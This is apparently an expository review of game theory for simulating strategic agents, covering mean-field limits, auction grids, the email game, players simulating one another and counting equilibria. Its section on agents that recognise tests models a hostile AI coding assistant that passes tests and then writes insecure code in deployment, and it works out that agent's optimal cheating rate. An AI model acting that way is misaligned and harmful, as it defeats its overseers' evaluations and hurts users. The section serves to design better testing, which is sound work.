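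Some mean-field equilibria also have no exact counterpart in games with finitely many players. *Convergence to the Mean Field Game Limit* (2018) studies a game in which players decide when to stop, and finds that some mean-field equilibria are limits of exact n-player equilibria while others are limits only of approximate ones. The paper therefore questions whether the second kind describes large populations at all.

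### How many players are enough?

Yardim, Goldman and He (2024), in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, bound the error for a given number of players. Suppose N players all use the equilibrium strategy of a mean-field game that lasts H steps. The most that any of them could gain by switching is at most a constant times

$$\frac{H^2}{\sqrt N}\cdot\frac{1-L^H}{1-L}.$$

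Here L limits how much a difference between two population distributions can grow in one step. A finite population always differs a little from the infinite one by chance, and if L is below 1, those differences shrink with each step. In that case, doubling a long horizon roughly quadruples the bound, and returning the bound to its original value takes sixteen times as many players.

If L is above 1, the differences can build up. A deviation of 1 per cent that doubles at every step passes 100 per cent after seven steps, by which time the mean-field strategy no longer fits the actual crowd. Yardim and colleagues prove that this limitation is real and not a weakness of their method. In some games, the possible gain grows in proportion to H unless N is at least of the order of 2ᴴ, which is about a billion players for 30 steps.

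Endless games with discounting have a similar worst case. With a discount factor of 0.99, halving the lower bound on the error takes about 6 × 10²⁰ times as many players. If the population's dynamics do not magnify differences, the error falls much faster, at a rate of 1/√N for N players.

*Equilibria of Dynamic Games with Many Players* (Adlakha, Johari and Weintraub, 2011) relates the quality of the approximation to market structure in industries where firms grow by investing or by learning from experience. When larger firms gain less from further growth, the market becomes fragmented and the approximation works well. If they gain more, one firm may come to dominate, and its rivals cannot treat its fluctuations as part of an average.

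The model also assumes that random shocks hit each player independently. The effect of a rainstorm that slows every driver does not average out, however many drivers there are. An analyst should look for dominant players and shared shocks before relying on a large N.

### A finer grid can converge on the worst choice

Suppose one player chooses a number s between 0 and 1 and receives s, or 0 if s is exactly 1. The best choice is 0.99 on a grid of hundredths and 0.999 on a grid of thousandths. As the grid gets finer, the best choice converges to 1, which gives the lowest payoff in the game. Upper hemicontinuity, which holds at every finite game, fails here because the payoff jumps at 1. The full game has no equilibrium, since the player can improve on any choice below 1 by moving closer to 1.

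Each grid solution is still a good choice. Choosing 0.99 has a regret of only 0.01 in the full game, so a developer could safely deploy it. It would be a mistake to treat the limit as the answer, or to let the deployed agent round 0.999 up to 1.

Payoffs jump in most auctions, because a slightly higher bid can turn a loser into a winner. Even so, equilibria on finer and finer grids can still converge to an equilibrium of the continuous auction. Suppose two bidders each value an item at 1, the higher bidder wins and pays their own bid, and a coin toss settles ties. On a grid of hundredths, both bidding 0.99 is an equilibrium, because each earns 0.005 on average and would earn nothing by bidding 0.98 or 1. As the grid becomes finer, this equilibrium bid converges to 1, and both bidding 1 is an equilibrium of the continuous auction.

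Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin gave general conditions in 1986 under which grids can be trusted in this way. Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026), in *All Games Have Equilibria*, summarise the three main ones:

- The jumps occur only on a set of lower dimension, such as the line on which two bids are equal, so that players can avoid them.
- The sum of all players' payoffs never drops suddenly in the limit.
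- The best payoff available to a player never rises suddenly when the others' choices reach a jump.

If these conditions hold and the grids eventually fill the whole range, any limit of their equilibria is an equilibrium of the continuous game. The auction meets the second condition because the winner's gain at a tie offsets the loser's loss. The one-player game violates it because the total payoff falls from nearly 1 to 0.

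Simon (1987) relaxed these conditions by requiring only that some sequence of grids works, not every sequence, and applied the result to firms choosing locations along a line. The weaker requirement covers games in which a dominant strategy has a higher payoff than any choice near it. If choosing exactly 1/√2 gives a payoff of 2 and every other choice gives at most 1, a grid of decimal fractions never gives the right answer because it leaves out 1/√2. A grid that includes 1/√2 does, but the analyst would need to know where the special choice is before building it.

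*Nash Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games* (Reny, 2020) reviews later work, which concentrates on whether an equilibrium exists. Reny's 1999 condition requires, roughly, that at any strategy profile that is not an equilibrium, some player has a better reply that remains better when the others change their strategies slightly. Such results can show that an equilibrium exists, but not that searching a grid of choices will find it.

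Another approach changes the payoffs at the jumps, for example by choosing a different rule for ties, so that an equilibrium exists. Khan and colleagues object that the rule for ties is part of an auction, so changing it means analysing a different auction. They instead enlarge the set of mixed strategies. In the one-player game, this allows a strategy that is below 1 but closer to 1 than any fixed number below it. The strategy earns 1, the limit of the grid payoffs, and with such strategies upper hemicontinuity holds for all bounded payoffs. But no agent can carry out that strategy exactly, so a developer would still deploy something like 0.99.

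### Equilibria that no grid finds

A grid can also miss equilibria, even when payoffs are continuous. *Nash Equilibria as Limits of Equilibria of Nearby Finite Games* (Dilmé, 2026) gives an example in which two players choose among 1, ½, ¼ and so on, as well as 0 and −1. Each fraction earns a small gain against an opponent who chooses 1 and a loss against an opponent who chooses the next smaller fraction. In one mixed equilibrium, these gains and losses cancel. Any finite grid has a smallest fraction, and at least one player can choose it without risking the loss that offsets its gain in the full game, so no sequence of exact grid equilibria converges to the original one.

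Changing one payoff for each player by a tiny amount restores the equilibrium on the grid. Dilmé generalizes this by proving that, for any equilibrium of a game with bounded payoffs and suitably closed and bounded sets of choices, there are grids whose near-equilibria converge to it. An analyst who accepts near-equilibria can therefore approximate any such equilibrium, but the theorem does not establish how fine the grid must be.

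Bids in real auctions come in whole cents or larger steps, so the grid is the real game and the continuous model is the approximation. *The importance of being discrete* (Rasooly and Gavidia-Calderon, 2020) compares the two when bidders' valuations are uniformly distributed. For a first-price auction with two bidders and an even number of possible valuations, the discrete game has an equilibrium very close to the continuous one. In an all-pay auction, where losers also pay their bids, any discreteness removes the symmetric pure equilibrium, and the paper's computations suggest that no pure equilibrium remains. A simulation of a real auction should therefore use the actual bid steps where feasible.

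### Checking learned bids on a grid

Developers can use a grid to check a strategy as well as to find one. They hold the rivals' strategies fixed, try each bid on the grid, and see whether any earns more than the learned bid. Suppose that changing a bid by some amount changes its expected payoff by at most K times that amount. If grid points are h apart and each estimated payoff is accurate to within ε, then

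$$\text{true regret}\ \le\ \text{estimated regret} + \frac{Kh}{2} + 2\varepsilon.$$

With K = 1 and 64 steps between 0 and 1, the grid term is about 0.008. The bound can hold even in an auction, because uncertainty about the rivals' bids often smooths the jump between losing and winning.

Without that smoothing, a grid can miss almost all of what a bidder could gain by changing its bid. Suppose a rival always bids 0.305 and the item is worth 0.35. On a grid of tenths, a bid of 0.3 loses and a bid of 0.4 wins at a loss of 0.05, so no bid on the grid makes a profit, but a bid of 0.31 would earn 0.04. *Verifying Approximate Equilibrium in Auctions* (2024) identifies such missed gains as the main difficulty. It bounds the error of estimates based on samples and gives conditions under which the best gain from a finite set of deviations is close to the best gain overall. The method also covers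 auctions in which one bidder's valuation carries information about the others'.

Auctions with several stages are harder to check because an early bid affects what happens later. *Equilibrium Computation in Multi-Stage Auctions and Contests* (Pieroth, Kohring and Bichler, 2023) trains neural networks to bid by playing against one another and then tests the strategies they learn. The test divides both the bids and the information a bidder receives into grids. It simulates every grid bid at every stage against the rivals' learned strategies. Working back from the last stage, it picks the bid with the highest average payoff in each situation and compares the total payoff from these bids with what the learned strategy earns.

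A coarse grid makes the estimated regret too small because it leaves out good replies, while too few simulations make it too large because the test picks the highest of many noisy averages. Pieroth and colleagues prove that, as the number of simulations and then the fineness of the grid increase without limit, the estimate is at least as large as the true regret against all pure strategies that vary gradually with a bidder's information. Their proof gives no error bound for a particular grid.

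The proof also assumes that the rivals' strategies vary gradually and that payoffs are continuous. To show why the first assumption matters, Pieroth and colleagues describe a follower who rewards a leader only for choosing exactly √2. No grid of binary fractions includes that number, so the test never finds the best reply. Payoffs are not continuous in auctions of indivisible goods, their main application, so the evidence for those auctions is experimental.

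That evidence is encouraging. In a two-stage auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, each bidder expects to earn about 0.25. For one training method, the test estimated a regret of 0.002, while the loss measured against the known equilibrium was indistinguishable from zero. In a four-stage auction where winners pay their own bids, the average estimate was −0.0016. True regret can't be negative, so a negative estimate suggests that the grid may be too coarse.

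Making the grid finer soon takes a lot of computing time and memory. Checking a two-stage game took about two minutes on one graphics processor, while checking a similar four-stage game took about five hours. In Pieroth, Kohring and Bichler (2025), *Technical Appendix for Deep Reinforcement Learning for Equilibrium Computation in Multi-Stage Auctions*, the standard grid has 64 points in each dimension, but for the four-stage auction it had to be reduced to 16 to fit in the processor's memory.

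## What happens when simulated players know different things from real ones?

A simulator can have the right payoffs, strategies, horizon and number of players and still give its agents different information from what real players have. Simulated agents often read the state of the game from a single program, so each can assume that the others have read it too. Deployed agents rely on their own sensors and on messages that may not arrive. That difference alone can remove a strict equilibrium, even when every real player is certain of the payoffs.

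Suppose two players each decide whether to attack a target or hold back. A joint attack is worth θ to each of them, a lone attacker gets θ − 1, and a player who holds back gets 0. Weinstein and Yildiz (2007), in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, use this game, which looks like this at θ = 0.4:

| | Second attacks | Second holds back |
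|---|---|---|
| **First attacks** | 0.4, 0.4 | −0.6, 0 |
| **First holds back** | 0, −0.6 | 0, 0 |

The game has two strict equilibria, one where both players attack and one where both hold back. Attacking together has a margin of 0.4, so it remains an equilibrium under any payoff error below 0.2. An attacker earns 0.4 minus the chance of attacking alone, so attacking is worthwhile if the other player is at least 60 per cent likely to attack.

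### Players who are certain but cannot coordinate

Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) showed how such an equilibrium can disappear. Suppose θ is 0.4 with a probability of 99 per cent and −0.4 otherwise. If it is −0.4, attacking is worse than holding back whatever the other player does. Only player 1 learns the value of θ. If it is 0.4, player 1's computer automatically emails player 2's, and the computers then confirm every message they receive, including confirmations. Each message has a 1 per cent chance of being lost, and the exchange stops when one is, after 100 messages on average. Each player sees only how many messages their own computer has sent.

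Player 1 holds back on learning that θ is −0.4. The other cases follow one from another:

1. Player 2 has received nothing. Either θ is −0.4 (probability 0.01), or θ is 0.4 and the first message went missing (0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099). So there is a 50.25 per cent chance that θ is −0.4 and player 1 is holding back. Attacking would lose about 0.5 on average even if player 1 attacked in the other case, so player 2 holds back.
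2. Player 1 knows that θ is 0.4 but has received no confirmation. Either the message went missing or the confirmation did, and there is a 50.25 per cent chance that it was the message. Player 2 would then have received nothing and be holding back. Attacking earns at most 0.4 − 0.5025, or about −0.10, so player 1 holds back.
3. Player 2 has received the first message but nothing since. There is a 50.25 per cent chance that player 1 never got the confirmation and is holding back, so player 2 holds back too.

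The same argument covers every later message. After 100 messages, both players know that θ is 0.4, know that the other knows it, and so on through nearly 100 levels. Yet in the only equilibrium, they both hold back and earn nothing. If a simulator gives θ to both agents directly, its value is common knowledge, meaning that these levels never end. The simulator would then have an equilibrium in which both attack, which the real game lacks.

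The players lose little on average by attacking anyway. Suppose player 1 attacks whenever θ is 0.4, and player 2 attacks after receiving the first message. Only a player 1 who has received no confirmation would gain by switching. This case arises about 2 per cent of the time and the gain is about 0.10, so the regret measured before the exchange begins is 0.002. Attacking is therefore a near-equilibrium in the sense that Jackson and colleagues used for perturbed games. But if player 1 learns from experience to wait for a confirmation, player 2 will have a reason to wait for one too, and the attacks may gradually stop.

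### One announcement can do more than a hundred confirmations

Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, points out that the result is surprising only if a high message count is close to common knowledge. Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, measured closeness differently, using common p-belief. With p set at 0.9, for example, an event is common p-belief if each player thinks it at least 90 per cent likely, thinks it at least 90 per cent likely that all of them do, and so on without end. This allows some doubt at each level, where common knowledge requires certainty, but the belief must still hold at every level.

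In the email game, the players never have common p-belief that θ is 0.4 for any p above 0.4975, however many messages arrive. This is because some player in the chain always thinks it slightly more likely than not that the other is one message behind. That level of common belief is too low to support an attack, which requires 0.6.

Suppose a single announcement to both players that θ is 0.4 replaces the emails. It reaches each player independently with a probability of 99 per cent, and neither confirms receipt. A player who hears it believes with 99 per cent probability that the other heard it too, so attacking earns 0.4 − 0.01 = 0.39. When both have heard it, the value of θ is common 0.99-belief, and attacking on hearing the announcement is an equilibrium. The players can coordinate even though they have fewer levels of certain knowledge than after a long exchange of emails. A developer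 could therefore improve coordination more with a log that all agents read than with another round of acknowledgements.

*Refinements and higher-order beliefs* (Kajii and Morris, 2020) gives the general rule behind both cases. Suppose each player has an action that is best whenever the others take theirs with probability at least p. Suppose also that, whenever a certain event occurs, the payoffs are the simulated ones and everyone believes with probability at least p that the event has occurred. Then there is an equilibrium in which everyone takes those actions whenever the event occurs. For example, if a joint attack were worth 0.55 instead of 0.4, attacking would be worthwhile as long as the other player had at least a 45 per cent chance of attacking. The emails would then be enough, because 49.75 per cent exceeds 45.

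### Three meanings of "close"

Whether a simulated equilibrium survives a small change in information depends on what counts as small. The table applies three definitions to the attack game at θ = 0.4.

| The real players' information is close to the simulated players' if | Both attack | Both hold back |
|---|---|---|
| The payoffs are very likely to be common p-belief, with p near 1 (Monderer and Samet) | Survives | Survives |
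| The payoffs are very likely to be the simulated ones (Kajii and Morris) | Can fail | Survives |
| The players' beliefs match the simulated ones through many levels (Weinstein and Yildiz) | Can fail | Can fail |

Under Monderer and Samet's definition, every strict equilibrium survives. Their condition holds, for instance, when players' peculiarities are independent. Suppose each deployed agent has an independent 1 per cent chance of running an old version that always holds back. An up-to-date agent is then 99 per cent sure that the other is too, so attacking together is still an equilibrium.

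Kajii and Morris (1997) call an equilibrium robust to incomplete information if every game with private information whose payoffs are almost always those of the original game has an equilibrium that produces nearly the same behaviour. Attacking fails this test because the email game's payoffs match the original game's 99 per cent of the time, and it would still fail if both 1 per cent figures were one in a million. Holding back passes because it is risk-dominant, meaning that a player who thinks the other is equally likely to attack or hold back would choose it. Kajii and Morris show that many games have no robust equilibrium, including some whose only Nash equilibrium is strict. An analyst's prediction may therefore be fragile even if it is the game's only equilibrium and is strict.

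Weinstein and Yildiz show that even holding back can fail, using a reversed version of the email game. Here θ is either 0.4 or 1.2 with equal probability, and at 1.2 attacking is best whatever the other player does. The network loses half of all messages, so a player waiting for a reply believes with probability two thirds that the other is one message behind. This exceeds the 60 per cent needed to justify attacking, so attacking spreads along the chain, as holding back did before, and everyone attacks. A player who has sent or received 20 messages in all knows that θ is 0.4 through 20 levels, as in the simulator, but attacking is the only reasonable choice.

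Kajii and Morris would not count this game as close to the simulated one, because θ is 0.4 only half the time. Long exchanges are also rare, since the chance of 20 messages in a row getting through is about one in a million. Weinstein and Yildiz ignore how likely a player was to end up in such an exchange, because in many real situations there was no earlier stage at which chance decided who would learn what. The players simply have beliefs, and an analyst can observe at most a few levels of those beliefs.

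Their theorem extends the example to all finite games, provided each action is the best choice under some possible payoffs. An action is rationalizable if it survives the repeated deletion of actions that are never a best reply. For any rationalizable action, an arbitrarily small change in beliefs can make it the only rationalizable one, and it remains so after any further change that is small enough. So if an analyst uses a selection argument, such as strategic stability, to choose among several rationalizable outcomes, an arbitrarily small change in beliefs can always overturn the choice.

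Penta (2013), in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, argues that the condition on payoffs is often stricter than necessary, because it essentially drops every assumption about payoffs that the players share. In the attack game, if everyone knows that θ is below 1, a lone attacker always loses. Both players holding back is then an equilibrium whatever else they believe, and no chain of messages can rule it out.

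Sensor errors can also determine which equilibrium players reach. Weinstein and Yildiz describe a 1993 model by Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme in which each player observes θ with a small private error. A player whose reading is exactly at the cut-off for attacking thinks the other player's reading is equally likely to be above or below it. Attacking then earns the cut-off minus ½ on average, and holding back earns 0, so the cut-off must be ½. Both equilibria exist for every θ between 0 and 1 if readings are exact, but slight noise makes players hold back at 0.4 and attack at 0.6. If the players also share a public forecast of θ, a sufficiently pessimistic forecast can make them hold back at 0.6, even though their private readings are much more accurate. Adding a little noise to a simulator therefore does not make it realistic unless the noise has the same structure as in deployment.

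Developers of deployed software usually know how messages travel and which sensors the agents share, and can build both into the simulator. Weinstein and Yildiz's result matters more when the simulation represents rival firms, because the analyst can only guess what the firms believe about one another.

### When an agent can recognise a test

Agents may also know they are in a simulation. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, treat test and deployment as two moves in one game. In their example, a company tests a coding assistant on 1,000 tasks and uses it on 10,000 real ones only if it writes secure code in every test. The company initially sees a 50% chance that the agent is hostile, meaning it wants insecure code to reach real users. A friendly agent always writes secure code.

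Suppose a hostile agent writes insecure code 1 per cent of the time, both in tests and in deployment. The probability that it passes all 1,000 tests is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.000043. If the agent passes, the probability that it is hostile falls from 1 in 2 to about 1 in 23,000.

The arithmetic is right, but it depends on the 1 per cent being a fixed property of the agent. A strategic agent chooses its behaviour based on what it believes about its situation. If it recognises every test, it can write secure code in all 1,000 tests and then insecure code 10,000 times in deployment. Hostile and friendly agents are then both certain to pass, so the odds stay even however many tests are run. The same applies to a group of agents that cooperate in a simulator they all recognise. Their cooperation is one part of an equilibrium of a larger game that includes deployment, where they may behave quite differently.

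### Tests that the agent cannot distinguish from deployment

Now suppose that test tasks look exactly like real ones and that the agent does not remember earlier tasks. Game theorists call this imperfect recall. The agent has to choose a single probability p of writing insecure code, which applies to both tests and deployment. If it gets 1 for each insecure output in deployment and 0 otherwise, its expected payoff is

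$$(1-p)^{1000}\times 10{,}000\,p,$$

the chance of passing multiplied by the number of insecure outputs if it passes. This is highest at p = 1/1001. The agent then passes about 37 per cent of the time and writes insecure code about 10 times in 10,000 tasks.

Suppose, as an intermediate case, that in 1 per cent of real tasks the agent notices a sign that could appear only in deployment. Its best plan is to write insecure code only when it sees such a sign, so it passes every test and then writes insecure code about 100 times in deployment. Extra tests would not catch it. If instead only tests contain signs of what they are, a task without such a sign is more likely to be real. The agent may then write insecure code on those tasks, and a test without a sign can catch it.

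| Hostile agent | Chance of passing | Odds that it is hostile after passing | Insecure outputs in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails 1 per cent of the time everywhere | 0.004% | 1 to 23,000 | 100 |
| Recognises every test | 100% | Even | 10,000 |
| Cannot tell tests from real tasks | 37% | 1 to 2.7 | 10 |
| Recognises 1 per cent of real tasks | 100% | Even | 100 |

When the agent cannot tell tests from real use, passing is fairly weak evidence that it is friendly, but the tests greatly limit the harm it does. With 2,000 tests, an unfriendly agent would still pass about 37 per cent of the time, but it would write insecure code only about five times.

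The outcome is sensitive to how the agent values secure work in deployment. If secure work is worth even 1 per cent as much to the agent as insecure work, its best plan is never to write insecure code, because doing so would risk losing 10,000 small rewards. If secure work instead has a negative value of the same size, the agent's best plan is to write insecure code about 1.1 per cent of the time, and it passes only about once in 57,000 attempts.

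Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, call these two effects disciplining and screening. Disciplining gives an agent a reason to behave, and screening catches it when it does not. *Friend or Foe* (2025) reports that, in its model, a tester who can run enough tests achieves the first best, the outcome it would get with no conflict of interest. The coding example is consistent with this result, since a million tests would reduce the expected number of insecure outputs to 0.01.

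Even a few tests can discipline an agent, as an example from Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, shows. The tester runs a test with a probability of 80 per cent and, if the agent passes, runs another with the same probability, up to a maximum of two. In deployment, acting badly is worth 10 to the agent and acting well is worth 1. Failing a test gives it 0. If the agent acts well with probability g, its expected payoff is

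$$(0.2 + 0.16g + 0.64g^2)(10 - 9g),$$

which is highest at g ≈ 0.55. So the agent's best plan is to act well more than half the time, although acting badly pays ten times as much. An agent that recognised the tests would act badly every time once deployed.

Tewolde and colleagues also allow several kinds of test, such as city and motorway driving for an autonomous vehicle. An agent might behave perfectly in the city because it hopes to misbehave on the motorway, so testers would learn little about its motorway driving from its city results. Computing an agent's best plan in such games is hard in the worst case. But in their experiments, methods that search for a local optimum solved a test problem with about 4 million decision-tree nodes in minutes.

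These guarantees hold only if the tester recognises bad behaviour. Kovařík and colleagues note that an agent that can do harm the tester would overlook will choose that kind of harm, and extra tests will not deter it. The guarantees also depend on realistic tests, which are hard to build for language models because they have sometimes correctly identified when they were being evaluated.

### When players can simulate one another

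In the cases so far, only an analyst or tester runs the simulation. If an agent's source code is available, another player can also run it before deciding how to deal with the agent, so simulation becomes a move in the real game. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, by Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, describes a saver who can entrust $100,000 to a company's investment program. If the company has instructed the program to cooperate, each side gains $25,000. If it has instructed the program to defect, the saver loses the $100,000 and the company gets $150,000. Without simulation, the saver refuses to invest in every equilibrium.

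Now the saver can pay $7,000 to run the program in a sandbox and learn exactly what it will do. In a new equilibrium, the company defects 7 per cent of the time, and the saver simulates with a probability of 5/6 and otherwise trusts blindly. Trusting blindly saves $7,000 but loses $100,000 whenever the program defects, so the two options are equally good at that defection rate. The company gets $25,000 by cooperating and the same on average by defecting, which gives it a one-in-six chance of $150,000. The saver now expects to gain $16,250 and the company $25,000.

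An analyst who left out the option to simulate would miss this equilibrium. The option does not guarantee trust, because the old outcome, in which the saver expects defection and refuses without simulating, is still an equilibrium. Cheaper simulation also does not lead the saver to simulate more often. If simulation cost $2,000, the saver in the cooperative equilibrium would still simulate five times in six, but the company would defect only 2 per cent of the time.

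Simulation can also make both players worse off. Suppose two partners could earn 100 each from a joint project, and one of them protects the proceeds with a secret password. The other partner would go to jail for a wrong guess, so they don't guess and the project goes ahead. But if the other partner can easily simulate the password holder, they can learn the password and steal the money. The holder expects this and refuses to join, so neither earns the 100.

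The effect of simulation depends heavily on whether it predicts random choices. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Sauerberg and colleagues, 2025) considers a similar trust game in which simulation reveals only the program's probability of cooperating. Cooperation earns each side 20, and defection costs the investor 100. Once the investor has paid to simulate, they will trust any program that cooperates more than 83.3 per cent of the time, because trusting it is profitable on average. The program's owner therefore has no reason to make it cooperate much more often than that. But at that rate the investor cannot recover the cost of simulating, so they don't simulate, and in the only equilibrium they refuse to trust the program.

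Simulation becomes useful again if the investor can also trust the program partially, with less to gain and less to lose. The owner must then keep the cooperation rate at about 88 per cent, because below that the investor would switch to partial trust, which is worse for the owner. At 88 per cent, full trust earns the investor almost 6, enough to cover a simulation cost of 2.

In all these games, the program a player simulates must be the same one they will face, and it must be unable to detect the sandbox. A company could supply false source code or change the program afterwards. A program that detected the sandbox could cooperate there and defect when real money was at stake.

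## Can repeated simulation find every equilibrium that matters?

An analyst can miss equilibria of the real game even if the simulator is right in every respect covered so far. The analyst can list equilibria by finding every profile in the payoff table with zero regret, whether or not players would ever arrive at it. The analyst can also sample them by letting simulated agents learn many times from different starting points and recording where they settle. Listing soon takes too much computation, and sampling finds only what the chosen learning process tends to reach.

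### A small game can have a million equilibria

Suppose two people each go to one of n places, and each gets 1 if they meet and 0 if they do not. They are in equilibrium if both go to the same place. They are also in equilibrium if both choose at random, with equal probability, from the same group of places, because every place in the group is then equally good and any other place earns nothing. There are 2ⁿ − 1 such groups, counting single places, so with 20 places the game has 1,048,575 equilibria. Only 20 of these are pure, meaning that each person always goes to the same place.

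In the 1990s, Thomas Quint and Martin Shubik conjectured that a two-player game with n strategies for each player has at most 2ⁿ − 1 equilibria, leaving aside games with exact ties, which can have infinitely many. *A Stable-Set Bound and Maximal Numbers of Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games* (2024) proved this for five strategies each, where the maximum is 31. The conjecture is false for six strategies, because Bernhard von Stengel constructed a game in 1999 with 75 equilibria, 12 more than the conjecture allows. Ickstadt, Theobald and von Stengel (2026), in *Equilibrium Numbers in Non-Square Bimatrix Games*, report that this construction gives about 2.414ⁿ equilibria as n grows, and that even random two-player games have exponentially many on average.

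The record-holding games need extremely precise payoffs. Ickstadt and colleagues call them numerically brittle and think they are unlikely to arise in practice, so an analyst with noisy estimates can probably disregard them. But each of the meeting game's million equilibria survives small enough payoff errors. Games have far fewer equilibria when one player has few strategies. If one player has three strategies and the other has 100, a game without ties has at most 201 equilibria.

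### Simple questions about a payoff table can be hard

Instead of listing every equilibrium, an analyst might only want to know whether there is more than one, whether some equilibrium gives every player at least a given payoff, or whether some equilibrium uses a particular set of strategies. Gilboa and Zemel (1989), in *Nash and Correlated Equilibria*, proved that these questions are NP-hard. This means that a fast method for answering any one of them in all games would also solve many famously difficult problems, and most researchers believe that no such method exists.

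*Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2002) proves most of these results with a single proof that turns a logic puzzle into a game. The puzzle is to set n variables to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. In the game, a player can name a setting for one variable, challenge the other player's settings, or opt out. If the puzzle has a solution, there is an equilibrium in which both players choose at random among its n settings. Settings that break a condition don't give an equilibrium, because a player gains by challenging them. Both players opting out is always an equilibrium.

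For example, suppose the puzzle has two variables and is solved only when both are true or both are false. The game then has nine strategies per player and exactly three equilibria, one for each solution and one in which both players opt out. In the version in Conitzer and Sandholm's *New Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria*, each player earns 1 at either solution equilibrium and a tiny amount ε at the opt-out equilibrium. With n variables, each player earns n − 1 at any solution equilibrium. An analyst who has found only the opt-out equilibrium would have to solve the puzzle to learn whether a far better one exists, so even a rough estimate of the best equilibrium's value is hard to compute. Counting the equilibria is as hard as counting the puzzle's solutions.

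These results concern the hardest cases as games grow. Conitzer and Sandholm note that methods that guess which strategies are played and then solve for their probabilities are often quite fast. Many empirical games have only a few strategies per player, so an analyst can usually list every equilibrium of the payoff table.

### Patient players have a continuum of equilibria

No list of equilibria can be complete when the same players meet repeatedly. This follows from the folk theorem for infinitely repeated games. If the players are patient enough, any average payoffs they could achieve together are produced by some equilibrium, provided each player gets more than the others could limit them to.

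In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 2 a round and mutual defection pays 0. Suppose two players agree to cooperate in every tenth round, defect in the other nine, and defect forever if either breaks the pattern. In a cooperative round, a player who follows the agreement gets 2 now and 2 again every ten rounds, while one who breaks it gets 3 now and nothing afterwards. With a discount factor δ, following it is at least as good if

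$$\frac{2}{1-\delta^{10}} \ \ge\ 3,$$

which holds for any δ of about 0.9 or more. The players then average 0.2 a round. Cooperating three or seven times in every ten rounds is also an equilibrium for patient players, and so is any other share.

The two players' payoffs need not be equal. If one player cooperates in every round and the other only in alternate rounds, they average 0.5 and 2.5 per round, respectively. The exploited player accepts this because refusing would bring 0 in every later round. A simulation in which two pricing programs settle on full cooperation has therefore found only one of a continuum of equilibria. However, the range of possible average payoffs is easy to work out from the one-round payoff table, and that range may be more useful for a deployment decision than any list of equilibria.

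### What repeated runs find

In a stag hunt, a player who hunts stag gets 4 if the other player does the same and 0 otherwise, while a player who hunts hare always gets 3. In a large population whose members play in random pairs, stag earns 4x on average when a share x of the population hunts stag, and hare earns 3. Each agent occasionally reconsiders and picks whichever option currently earns more, so agents switch to stag when x is above ¾ and to hare when it is below.

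The set of starting points from which a process arrives at an equilibrium is that equilibrium's basin of attraction. If the starting share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, a quarter of runs end with everyone hunting stag and three quarters with everyone hunting hare. The chance that ten runs all miss the stag equilibrium is 0.75¹⁰, or 5.6 per cent. In general, if an equilibrium's basin contains a share b of the starting points, the chance of missing it in n runs is (1 − b)ⁿ. To find it with 95 per cent confidence, an analyst needs

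$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-b)}$$

runs. That is 11 runs for the stag equilibrium and 299 for an equilibrium with a 1 per cent basin.

The stag hunt has a third equilibrium, in which exactly three quarters of the population hunt stag. A run ends there only if it starts there, and the slightest disturbance moves it away, so an analyst will not find it however many random starts they try. The same problem is larger in the meeting game with 20 places. Under a similar process, an analyst would need 72 runs on average to see all 20 pure equilibria and would never see any of the 1,048,555 mixed ones.

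The size of a basin depends on the learning process as well as the payoffs. Suppose the hunters come from two separate groups, such as buyers and sellers, and each group adjusts to the other at the same steady rate. With the same payoffs as before, only one in twelve starting points leads to the stag equilibrium, and a set of ten runs has a 42 per cent chance of missing it. Where runs start also matters, because a run in the single population never reaches stag if untrained agents hunt it less than half the time. This may partly explain why none of the independently trained pairs in Lerer and Peysakhovich's grid game learned to hunt the stag together.

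The figure of 299 therefore applies only to equilibria that the simulated process can reach, and only if the runs are independent. A thousand runs that all begin from the same pretrained model are much weaker evidence than a thousand runs with separate starts.

Completed runs give a rough estimate of how likely the next run is to find a new equilibrium. If 4 runs out of 100 each ended at an equilibrium that no other run reached, the Good–Turing estimate of that chance is about 4 per cent.

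Some researchers treat these frequencies as the result of interest. According to Wellman and colleagues, Phelps and co-authors measured a trading strategy's fitness by the size of its basin. *α-Rank*, a ranking method published in 2019, weights each combination of strategies by how long an evolutionary process spends there. In a game where two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, the process spends equal time in the two coordinated outcomes and almost none in the others.

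### Learning need not settle at an equilibrium

Sampling assumes that runs settle. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, proved that in some games no learning rule of a very general kind settles reliably. Their result covers rules that are deterministic and continuous and that leave players where they are at every Nash equilibrium. If players start at profile x, let φ(t, x) be their profile after time t. Milionis and colleagues call the rule Nash convergent if some continuous function V assigns each profile a number from 0 to 1 such that:

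- if x is not an equilibrium, V(φ(t, x)) < V(x) for every t > 0;
- V is constant on each connected set of equilibria.

If V is height, players must always move downhill until they reach an equilibrium, and equilibria that form one connected set must all be at the same height. By the theorem, there is a game for which no rule is Nash convergent, in either continuous or discrete time.

The proof uses a game that Kohlberg and Mertens had studied. Each cell gives the first player's payoff, then the second's.

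| | Second plays 1 | Second plays 2 | Second plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First plays 1** | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **First plays 2** | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| **First plays 3** | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

The six pure equilibria are (1,1), (1,3), (2,3), (2,2), (3,2) and (3,1). One player switches between two equally good strategies to get from each equilibrium to the next, and from the last back to the first. Every mixture of those two strategies is also an equilibrium, so the equilibria form a closed ring. The set of all strategy profiles has no hole through it. If every path ran downhill to the ring, the rule would continuously shrink this set into a thin band around the ring. This is impossible because the band has a hole, and the set would have to tear to form one.

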